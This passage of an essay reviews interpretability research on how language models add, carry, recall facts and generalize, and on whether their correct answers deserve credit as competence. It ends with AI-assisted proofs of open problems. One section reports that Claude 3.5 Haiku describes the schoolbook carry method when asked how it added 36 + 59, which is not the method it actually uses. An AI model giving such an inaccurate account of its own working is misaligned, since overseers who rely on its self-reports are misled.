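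GPT-J's activations at the equals sign also fit a helix for the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two inputs to that position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in later layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is weaker at the crucial step, because they suspect that the neurons combine the two helices using the trigonometric identities but could not isolate that calculation. Nanda and colleagues had left a similar gap, which other researchers later narrowed for small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama than in the other two models, and they say the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses.

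### Two paths to 95

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, computes 36 + 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method they used. It replaces a model's neurons with units that are easier to interpret and maps how these units affect one another on a single prompt.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model adds along parallel paths, with one estimating the sum's rough size and another determining its last digit. Beckmann and Queloz write that the rough path puts the sum at about 92, another path determines that it ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

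The model needs both the estimate of 92 and the final digit of 5 to reach 95. The answer would be overdetermined only if each were enough on its own. If the answer manifests a competence, the seat of that competence must include several paths and whatever combines them.

When users ask the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. Researchers therefore cannot find out how a model adds by asking it, though the mistaken explanation doesn't make the answer lucky.

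Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore have other paths to 95 that nobody has found.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case that looks more like overdetermination. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. One path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut went directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model uses the two-step path. The shortcut alone might have been enough to produce Austin, but this experiment does not test that.

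### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic neither by a general algorithm nor by memorizing answers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and described Llama-3-8B in most detail. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of that model's performance.

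Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron raises the logits of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction is in that range, so it helps with 226 − 68 = 158. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation into types like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", in which each rule slightly favours the right answer and many rules together give it the highest logit.

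They tested this by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems to which that rule applied by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. For individual problems, switching off neurons from all the types that applied lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

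On average, more neurons were applicable to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at different points in its training. The rules accumulated gradually from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Step 23,000 was the first point they examined at which the model was good at arithmetic. In the small network, addition replaced stored answers, but they found no sign that the rules in Pythia-6.9B had replaced an earlier mechanism.

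Kantamneni and Tegmark's description overlaps with that of Nikankin and colleagues, even though the first seems to report one algorithm and the second none in the same models. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, and it also responds to one place on the circle with period 10. Single neurons in the small network also predict the sum poorly, but together they add almost perfectly.

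The remaining disagreement is about how systematically the rules combine. In the small network, one formula covers nearly all the neurons at a given frequency. Nikankin and colleagues needed many types of rule and could not classify 9% of the neurons. They acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognize, so this may partly reflect their choice of types. They also studied only models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, and models that split it into digits may add differently.

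Under either description, these models do more than look up memorised answers. A rule that favours answers from 150 to 180 applies to thousands of pairs of numbers, including pairs the model has never seen. A model that reaches a right answer by combining many such rules is not recalling it by rote, even if no single procedure produces the answer.

### How Llama adds months

Questions about months are a natural test of whether a large model adds like the small network, because months wrap around, so six months after August is February. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, so it could in principle find the answer by moving halfway around the circle from August.

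Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that, to work out which month is six months after August, the model instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same mechanism for days of the week, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums.

The model correctly answered 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours when the question did not go beyond one full cycle. Most of its mistakes were on questions where the count had to wrap around, such as two months after December.

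To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues searched each layer for a small set of directions that carried one piece of information, such as the starting month. They then copied that information from one question to another. For example, copying only "October" from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. These swaps worked over 95% of the time just before the neurons of layer 18 but much less often just after them, which suggests that those neurons combine the two inputs. At the position where the model produces its answer, the researchers could not reliably detect a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

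Feucht and colleagues then copied results from one task into another. Copying the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February, and such copying worked about as often as the model normally answers comparable questions correctly. They also copied the result for six months after August into an ordinary sum, and the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of the copies into sums gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none gave a month.

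Sums of 9 and 21 provide the clearest evidence that the model computes the full sum before wrapping it around, rather than rotating around a circle of months. Both sums lead to September, so they would end at the same place on a 12-month circle. But when Feucht and colleagues transplanted the two results into ordinary sums, the model gave different numbers.

The model does use circles for the sum, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not 12 for months, 7 for weekdays or 24 for hours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study by the company where several of the researchers work, goes through 6 + 8:

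- On the circle with period 2, both numbers are at 0, so the sum is at 0.
- On the circle with period 5, they are at 1 and 3, so the sum is at 4.
- On the circle with period 10, they are at 6 and 8, so the sum is at 4.

These results fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the larger circles narrow the choice to 14. Llama therefore performs several small modular additions at once, which is the part of the small network's procedure that it most clearly shares:

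| | Small network, modulo 113 | Llama-3.1-8B, months |
|---|---|---|
| Adds on several circles at once | yes | yes |
| Has groups of neurons for different circles | yes | yes |
| Circles fit the task's modulus | yes | no, they fit base 10 |
| Numbers share a place on a circle | never | often |
| Wrap-around | part of the rotation | a separate, later step |

Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of its adding. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

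About 17 of the neurons apply one set of weights to the starting month, day or hour and another to the number to be added, then multiply the two results. The small network's neurons have no such built-in multiplication. Llama may therefore combine its inputs differently, even where the circles look alike.

Feucht and colleagues also changed the sum's position on the circles directly. For four months after March, the sum is 7, and moving its position to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The method worked across all the tasks, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. Goodfire therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete." The model may also store the sum in some other form that small changes to the circles don't override.

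The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how the model turns 14 into February. It still shows that a right answer about months manifests two abilities, one for adding and one for converting the sum into a month. The model can add correctly and still give the wrong month, so a wrong month is poor evidence that it cannot add. On the month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, transplants revealed the correct sum, 30 in this case, 63% of the time.

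Success also depends on how the question is worded. Llama-3.1-8B answered most questions about hours correctly, but it could not do addition modulo 24 when the question stated the modulus. In Sosa's terms, its competence depends on a situation where the problem is about time.

### The same waves without the same structure

Llama contains a circle of months but doesn't use it to add. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wave may not even be enough to read off a number's remainder. The paper examines number embeddings in transformers such as GPT-2, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, in language models with other designs, and in GloVe and FastText, two older systems that represent words as lists of numbers. All of them have strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. So does a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round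 numbers more often.

To find out how such waves are useful, Fu and colleagues trained three models with about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of text: a transformer, a newer design called Gated DeltaNet, and an LSTM, a design from the 1990s. They then trained a simple classifier to tell a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100, the classifier scored 85 for the transformer and 78 for Gated DeltaNet. It did no better than guessing for the LSTM, although the LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

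Fu and colleagues prove that such a classifier needs a wave with the right period, but that even an arbitrarily strong wave may not be enough. A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose a model places each number below 100 on a line, at a position equal to three times its last digit plus its tens digit:

position = 3 × last digit + tens digit

The position rises as the number goes from 0 to 9, drops at 10, and rises again, so the Fourier transform finds a strong wave with period 10. But 13, 42 and 71 all land at position 10, so the position alone doesn't determine the last digit. In the LSTM, differences between numbers with the same last digit similarly hide the differences between last digits.

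The training text also matters. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in it with a random one, keeping only how often each number appeared. A transformer trained on this text still had the waves, but the classifier did no better than guessing. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the waves, but usable remainders depend on which words and other numbers a number appears with.

Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition. When numbers were too long for one token, the models had to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, and they formed circles. When every number fit into one token, the models formed circles with some optimizers but not others. So even models trained only on addition do not always learn it in the form found in the small network.

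Fu and colleagues criticize researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, for inferring modular structure from waves. The criticism applies less to Nanda and colleagues, because they did not rely on the waves alone. It applies more to anyone who finds waves in a large model's embeddings and concludes that the model adds by rotation. A successful classifier would not justify that conclusion either, since it shows only that the information is present. The transplants in Llama are better evidence, because they change the model's answers.

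### Carrying between digits

Longer sums require carries, which the small network never handles. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied carries in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must compute the carry into a column before it has written the digits to the right.

In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the units column to 11. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential of a column as

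r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. For the hundreds column, this is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6, and the full sum is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry potential, with some error, and then rounds it down. If so, its mistakes should be off by one and cluster where the potential is close to a whole number, which is the pattern they found. For instance, if the columns to the right add up to 9, 9 and 9, the potential is 0.999 and the carry is 0, but a slight overestimate would make the carry 1.

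The model's internal numbers fit this account. In its last layer, they formed ten clusters, one for each digit it could write next, and each cluster split into smaller groups by carry. Wrong answers lay mostly in the gaps between clusters. A classifier could often read the correct digit from the last layer even when the model wrote a wrong one. Wen and colleagues used separate estimates of the column total and the carry potential to detect and correct these mistakes.

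If this account is right, some of the model's correct digits depend more on luck than others. With a potential of 1.51, the estimate can be off by almost half a unit in either direction and still give a carry of 1, but with a potential of 0.999, an overestimate of just 0.001 makes the digit wrong. When the model gets the digit right, its output doesn't show how close it came to a mistake.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that the account does not extend to multiplication. They gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, the account predicted its error rates less accurately than assuming a constant rate did. The model made 3,542 mistakes in the tens digit, and in 92.7% of them the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one, compared with about 44% expected by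 chance.

This would make sense if Qwen3.5-2B worked out whether a digit is odd or even separately from the digit itself, much as Llama-3.1-8B has two neurons for odd and even sums. But Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B showed no such pattern, and Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, not their mechanisms. A result about one model's arithmetic may not hold for another model or for a different operation in the same model.

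The models in these studies are small or several years old, so their mistakes do not show how accurately the strongest models of late 2026 add. Chatbots also often pass long calculations to other software, which then does the adding, though the answer may still show that the chatbot is good at choosing a tool.

### A motley mix of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz argue that results like these make it harder to say whether a language model understands what it is doing. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model can develop for one task, so a model acquires a "motley mix" of them, from stored passages and shallow rules to general principles, and uses many at the same time. They compare the model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

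Their argument concerns how far people should trust such a system:

1. People earn a robust kind of trust by bringing many cases under a few principles.
2. A language model's right answer may come from a principle, from shallow rules or from a mixture.
3. Even a wide range of right answers does not show which of these produced them.
4. Where a model does contain a principled mechanism, other mechanisms may overrule it.

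Therefore, even a very successful language model does not earn the trust that people give to someone who relies on a few principles.

Beckmann and Queloz support the fourth premise with research on logic. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly processes the form of an argument. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, for example that all apples are vegetation and all vegetation is an institution. Mechanisms that respond to content had outweighed the one that responds to form.

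Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and recall of facts but left logical reasoning largely intact. This suggests that general and narrow mechanisms coexist in one model and partly use different weights.

An obvious reply is that people combine methods too. Psychologists have found that people rely heavily on shortcuts and competing mental processes. A pupil might notice that 36 + 59 is a little under 100, work out that it ends in 5, and answer 95. A teacher would give the pupil full credit, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do something similar.

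Beckmann and Queloz accept that a system can use shortcuts and still understand. But they argue that people can notice when a shortcut is unreliable and override it, and that people look for simpler principles that explain more. They think language models lack this drive towards simplicity and have little central control over their mechanisms.

This is a good reason to trust people more, but a language model may still deserve credit for a right answer. Judging when to rely on a method is necessary for what Sosa calls full aptness, but not for ordinary aptness. Several mechanisms can form one competence if they work together reliably over a wide range of sums. An estimate of the sum's size and a separate calculation of its last digit can do this, because each applies to every pair of numbers and supplies what the other lacks.

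The argument works better as a point about evidence. In the small network, ablation almost ruled out a second way of getting new sums right. But Llama still got 24% of ordinary sums right after Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons, so the rest of the model can produce some correct answers without them. To credit Llama with a particular sum, a researcher would have to find out what those neurons and the rest of the model each contributed to the answer.

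## Memorizing and generalizing in large-model training

The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart shows that training can replace stored answers with a general method. It is tempting to conclude that large language models go through the same change, and that their right answers come from general methods too. But that conclusion runs together three claims:

1. Training can produce a generalizing mechanism.
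2. Training often produces one.
3. This particular answer came from one.

The small network proves the first claim, since one example is enough to show that something can happen. It is poor evidence for the second, because researchers chose modular addition for its simplicity, and networks learned no general method for some of the other operations that Power and colleagues tried. The third claim is about individual answers, and even in the small network, researchers needed ablations and a complete list of the training pairs to support it.

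### How language-model training differs

The conditions of pretraining, in which language models learn to predict the next token of a text, are very different from those of the small network:

| | Modular addition | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | closed, 12,769 pairs | open |
| Compact, exact rule | covers every pair | covers some material, such as arithmetic |
| Passes over the data | up to 40,000 | about one |
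| Weight decay | 1 | typically about 0.1 |
| Tasks | one | very many at once |

A model that sees its training text about once has little chance to memorize most passages by repetition, and it also lacks the storage to do so. Song and Ye found that the time their small transformers needed to memorize random data depended on how much of the network's storage the data would fill. By their formula, memorizing takes about 15 epochs if the data would fill 2% of the storage and about 3,100 if it would fill half. If their estimate of storage per weight held for a model with 8 billion weights, the model could store about one bit for every 160 tokens in a training text of a trillion tokens. Large models may store several times as much per weight, but they still have to rely mostly on patterns that many passages share, with or without weight decay.

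Longer training does not always favour the general method, however. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The network could predict the next state by recognizing the chain and recalling its probabilities, or by estimating the probabilities from the given sequence. The second method works for any chain.

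The variety of the training data determined whether the network memorized or generalized. With few chains in the training set, it memorized them. With more, it first generalized and later switched to memorizing, which lowered the training loss further. This is the reverse of grokking. The network seemed to keep generalizing indefinitely only above a second, higher number of chains.

### Facts without a rule

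A model can learn a general method only where one exists. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict another person's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls such facts arbitrary. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears many times in their training text, but other birthdays may appear only once, for instance in an obituary. The paper links a model's errors to the share of facts that appear exactly once, which also indicates how many facts of that type are missing from the text.

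In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text must invent arbitrary facts at a certain rate. But they find no statistical reason for models to make such errors on systematic facts like sums.

A model that correctly gives Einstein's birthday succeeds through its competence at recall. If it gives the right date for someone who never appeared in its training text, it has made a lucky guess, with odds of about 1 in 365. Training it on more people's birthdays would not enable it to compute the date. The claim that training often produces generalizing mechanisms can therefore be true only of subjects that have rules.

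### Delayed generalization in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Li and colleagues compared ten versions of the model saved at equal intervals during pretraining. They used 10,000 passages from the training text and 10,000 test items for each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value.

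The model reached this point at different times for different passages, and its test performance started to improve steadily only after it had memorized many of them. It had to memorize more passages in mathematics and code than in the other two subjects before it improved. When Li and colleagues paired groups of passages with similar test items, the passages memorized later had longer delays. They call this local grokking because the model did not generalize all at once.

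They also recorded each passage's route, meaning which experts the model used for it. After memorization, the routes of different passages became more alike, although the loss had stopped falling. The difference between routes correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 in the four subjects, while the training loss had no consistent relation to test accuracy.

These results are weaker evidence of a change from memorizing to generalizing than they may seem. In single-pass training, a model can have a low loss on a passage because it has learned to predict that kind of text, sometimes before it has seen the passage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have counted this as generalization. They also grouped test items by when the model began to answer them consistently, which partly produces a sharp rise at that point. The correlations come from at most ten versions of the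 model, taken while accuracy was rising, and any quantity that changed steadily over that period would correlate strongly with accuracy.

The study of OLMoE shows that a large model's organization and test performance can keep changing after its loss on earlier text has levelled off. But similar routes show only that passages use the same experts, not what those experts compute. The study has no equivalent of excluded loss, which Nanda and colleagues used to show that their network came to answer the same training pairs in a different way.

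Grammar may be a better place to look for generalization, because its rules apply to sentences a model has never seen. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) traces delayed generalization across saved versions of a model, using pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differ in a single detail.

### Two-step reasoning

Language models also have to combine facts. Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can infer that Barack's wife was born in 1964. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to make such inferences without writing down the intermediate step.

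An eight-layer transformer trained on 40,000 basic facts about 2,000 invented entities, each linked to others through 20 relations. It also trained on about 274,000 two-step conclusions, all drawn from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

After about 14,000 steps, the network's accuracy was over 99% on its training data but at most 9.2% on unseen conclusions from the first group of facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of those conclusions right. Its accuracy on conclusions from the reserved 5% was still zero after 2 million steps.

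Weight decay was only 0.1, so a weight that no longer helped would have taken about 69,000 steps to halve. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as in modular addition.

Wang and colleagues explained both results by swapping activations between questions. In the trained network, the lower layers look up the first fact and find the linking entity, Michelle in the example. The upper layers then look up the second fact, so they need their own copy of it. Storing each fact twice takes at most 80,000 entries, while memorizing all the facts and conclusions takes about 314,000, so the two-step mechanism is more efficient. But the reserved facts never served as a second step in training, so the network didn't learn to copy them into the upper layers. It still found the right linking entity for questions about these facts, but failed at the second lookup.

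When the same researchers trained a network to compare two entities, for instance by age, it succeeded with reserved facts too. It looked up both ages in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

This limit doesn't show up in modular addition because each of the 113 numbers appears in about 34 training pairs as the first number and about 34 as the second, so the network practises with every number in both places. The two-step network also generalized to new cases, but only for facts it had practised combining. Its right answers on those cases can manifest a competence to combine facts, though a narrower one than perfect accuracy on unseen questions would suggest.

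*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) later closed the gap by changing only how training presented the single facts, without altering the network's design or training it on more conclusions. The network combined the reserved facts only when training placed them where a second step would occur and the network represented them there in the same way as the facts it had practised with. The failure that Wang and colleagues found therefore depends on the training data and is not a fixed limit of transformers.

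*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes the link between grokking and reasoning. It studied transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers. On familiar facts, a network that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as one that had. The paper concludes that grokking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to develop a general mechanism.

It is uncertain how often this ability develops in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a year. The largest models had 8 billion weights and had trained on a trillion tokens, but none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest runs did slightly better than guessing, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.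 According to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the linking entity is often present in other language models, but the higher layers do not use it.

None of these tests allow the model to write out its reasoning. A model that first writes "Michelle" can look up her birth year in a fresh pass through all its layers, so it does not need a second copy of the fact. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis that makes this point. A model that fails a task without written reasoning may therefore succeed with it. Results for models of this size also do not show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

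### Weights that many texts share

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memorization from more general abilities in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Directions that matter for many texts have high curvature on average, while a direction that matters only for reciting a single passage may have high curvature for that passage but almost none when averaged over all texts.

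The researchers estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens, divided the weights of three late layers into components, and removed those with the lowest curvature. Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4%. Other abilities suffered less:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
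| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

A similar edit worked on an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. The classifier repeated 81.6% of the wrong labels before the edit and 3.5% afterwards, and the share of mislabelled images that it classified correctly rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. As in the network of Doshi and colleagues, removing the weights responsible for the wrong labels revealed an ability to generalize. With stronger weight decay, the weights used for memorizing were usually easier to tell apart from those used for generalizing.

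These results support the claim that large models often have mechanisms that serve many inputs. The result for mathematics is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It may have lost either memorized sums or a precise mechanism for adding that few texts require, and Merullo and colleagues say they cannot tell which. Curvature measures how many texts the model uses a set of weights for, not whether the weights follow a rule. The small network uses its rotations for every input, because every input is a sum, but the same rotations in a language model might look like specialized weights.

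### From a mechanism to an answer

Suppose a language model correctly says that Barack's wife was born in 1964. It may have combined two facts, or it may have read that sentence in training. Wang and colleagues believe that before their network grokked, it mostly linked such questions directly to stored answers. After grokking, it gave the same answers to its training questions. Knowing that a two-step mechanism exists, or how common it is in other models, isn't enough to determine how the language model arrived at 1964.

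Beckmann and Queloz argue that researchers should ask which mechanisms perform a given task within one model, rather than how sophisticated language models are as a class. To credit a model for a particular answer, researchers also have to find out what produced that answer. They could check whether the sentence occurs in the training text, and replace the model's representation of Michelle with that of someone else to see whether the year changes. Research on a small network cannot replace these checks.

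### Competence without a known mechanism

A model can also be competent when nobody has explained how it works. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, and most experts agreed. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

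OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or directed at this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

No one has reverse engineered how the model found the proof, but there is good evidence that it succeeded through competence. The model could not have recalled the proof, because nobody had one. Luck is also implausible, since a long proof fails if one essential step is wrong. Researchers had to look inside the modular addition network to rule out a lookup table, but a proof of an open problem largely rules out memorization without that inspection.

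The model did recall parts of the argument. Number theorists already knew the tools it used, and the new idea was to apply them to this problem in geometry. Human mathematicians also work this way and deserve credit for it. A more serious reservation is that one success does not establish a stable disposition. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős's problems. If it had failed on nearly all of them after many attempts, that would show its ability was much less reliable.

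Later successes make a fluke very unlikely. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems, from sphere packing to quantum games. An internal version of the company's next major model generated the arguments with about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 records of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were only partly solved. The review cannot give a success rate, because people seldom write papers about failed attempts, but it shows successes on many problems.

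This evidence supports crediting the models with competence at proving theorems. It does not show whether that competence is one general ability or many narrower ones working together, as in language models' arithmetic. It also does not show that the same models compute their answers to easier questions, because they may have memorized those answers.

When people and models work together, a proof also does not show whose competence it manifests. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, together with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it. These programs can confirm that every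 step is valid, but dividing the credit between Alpöge and Claude would require a record of which ideas came from whom.
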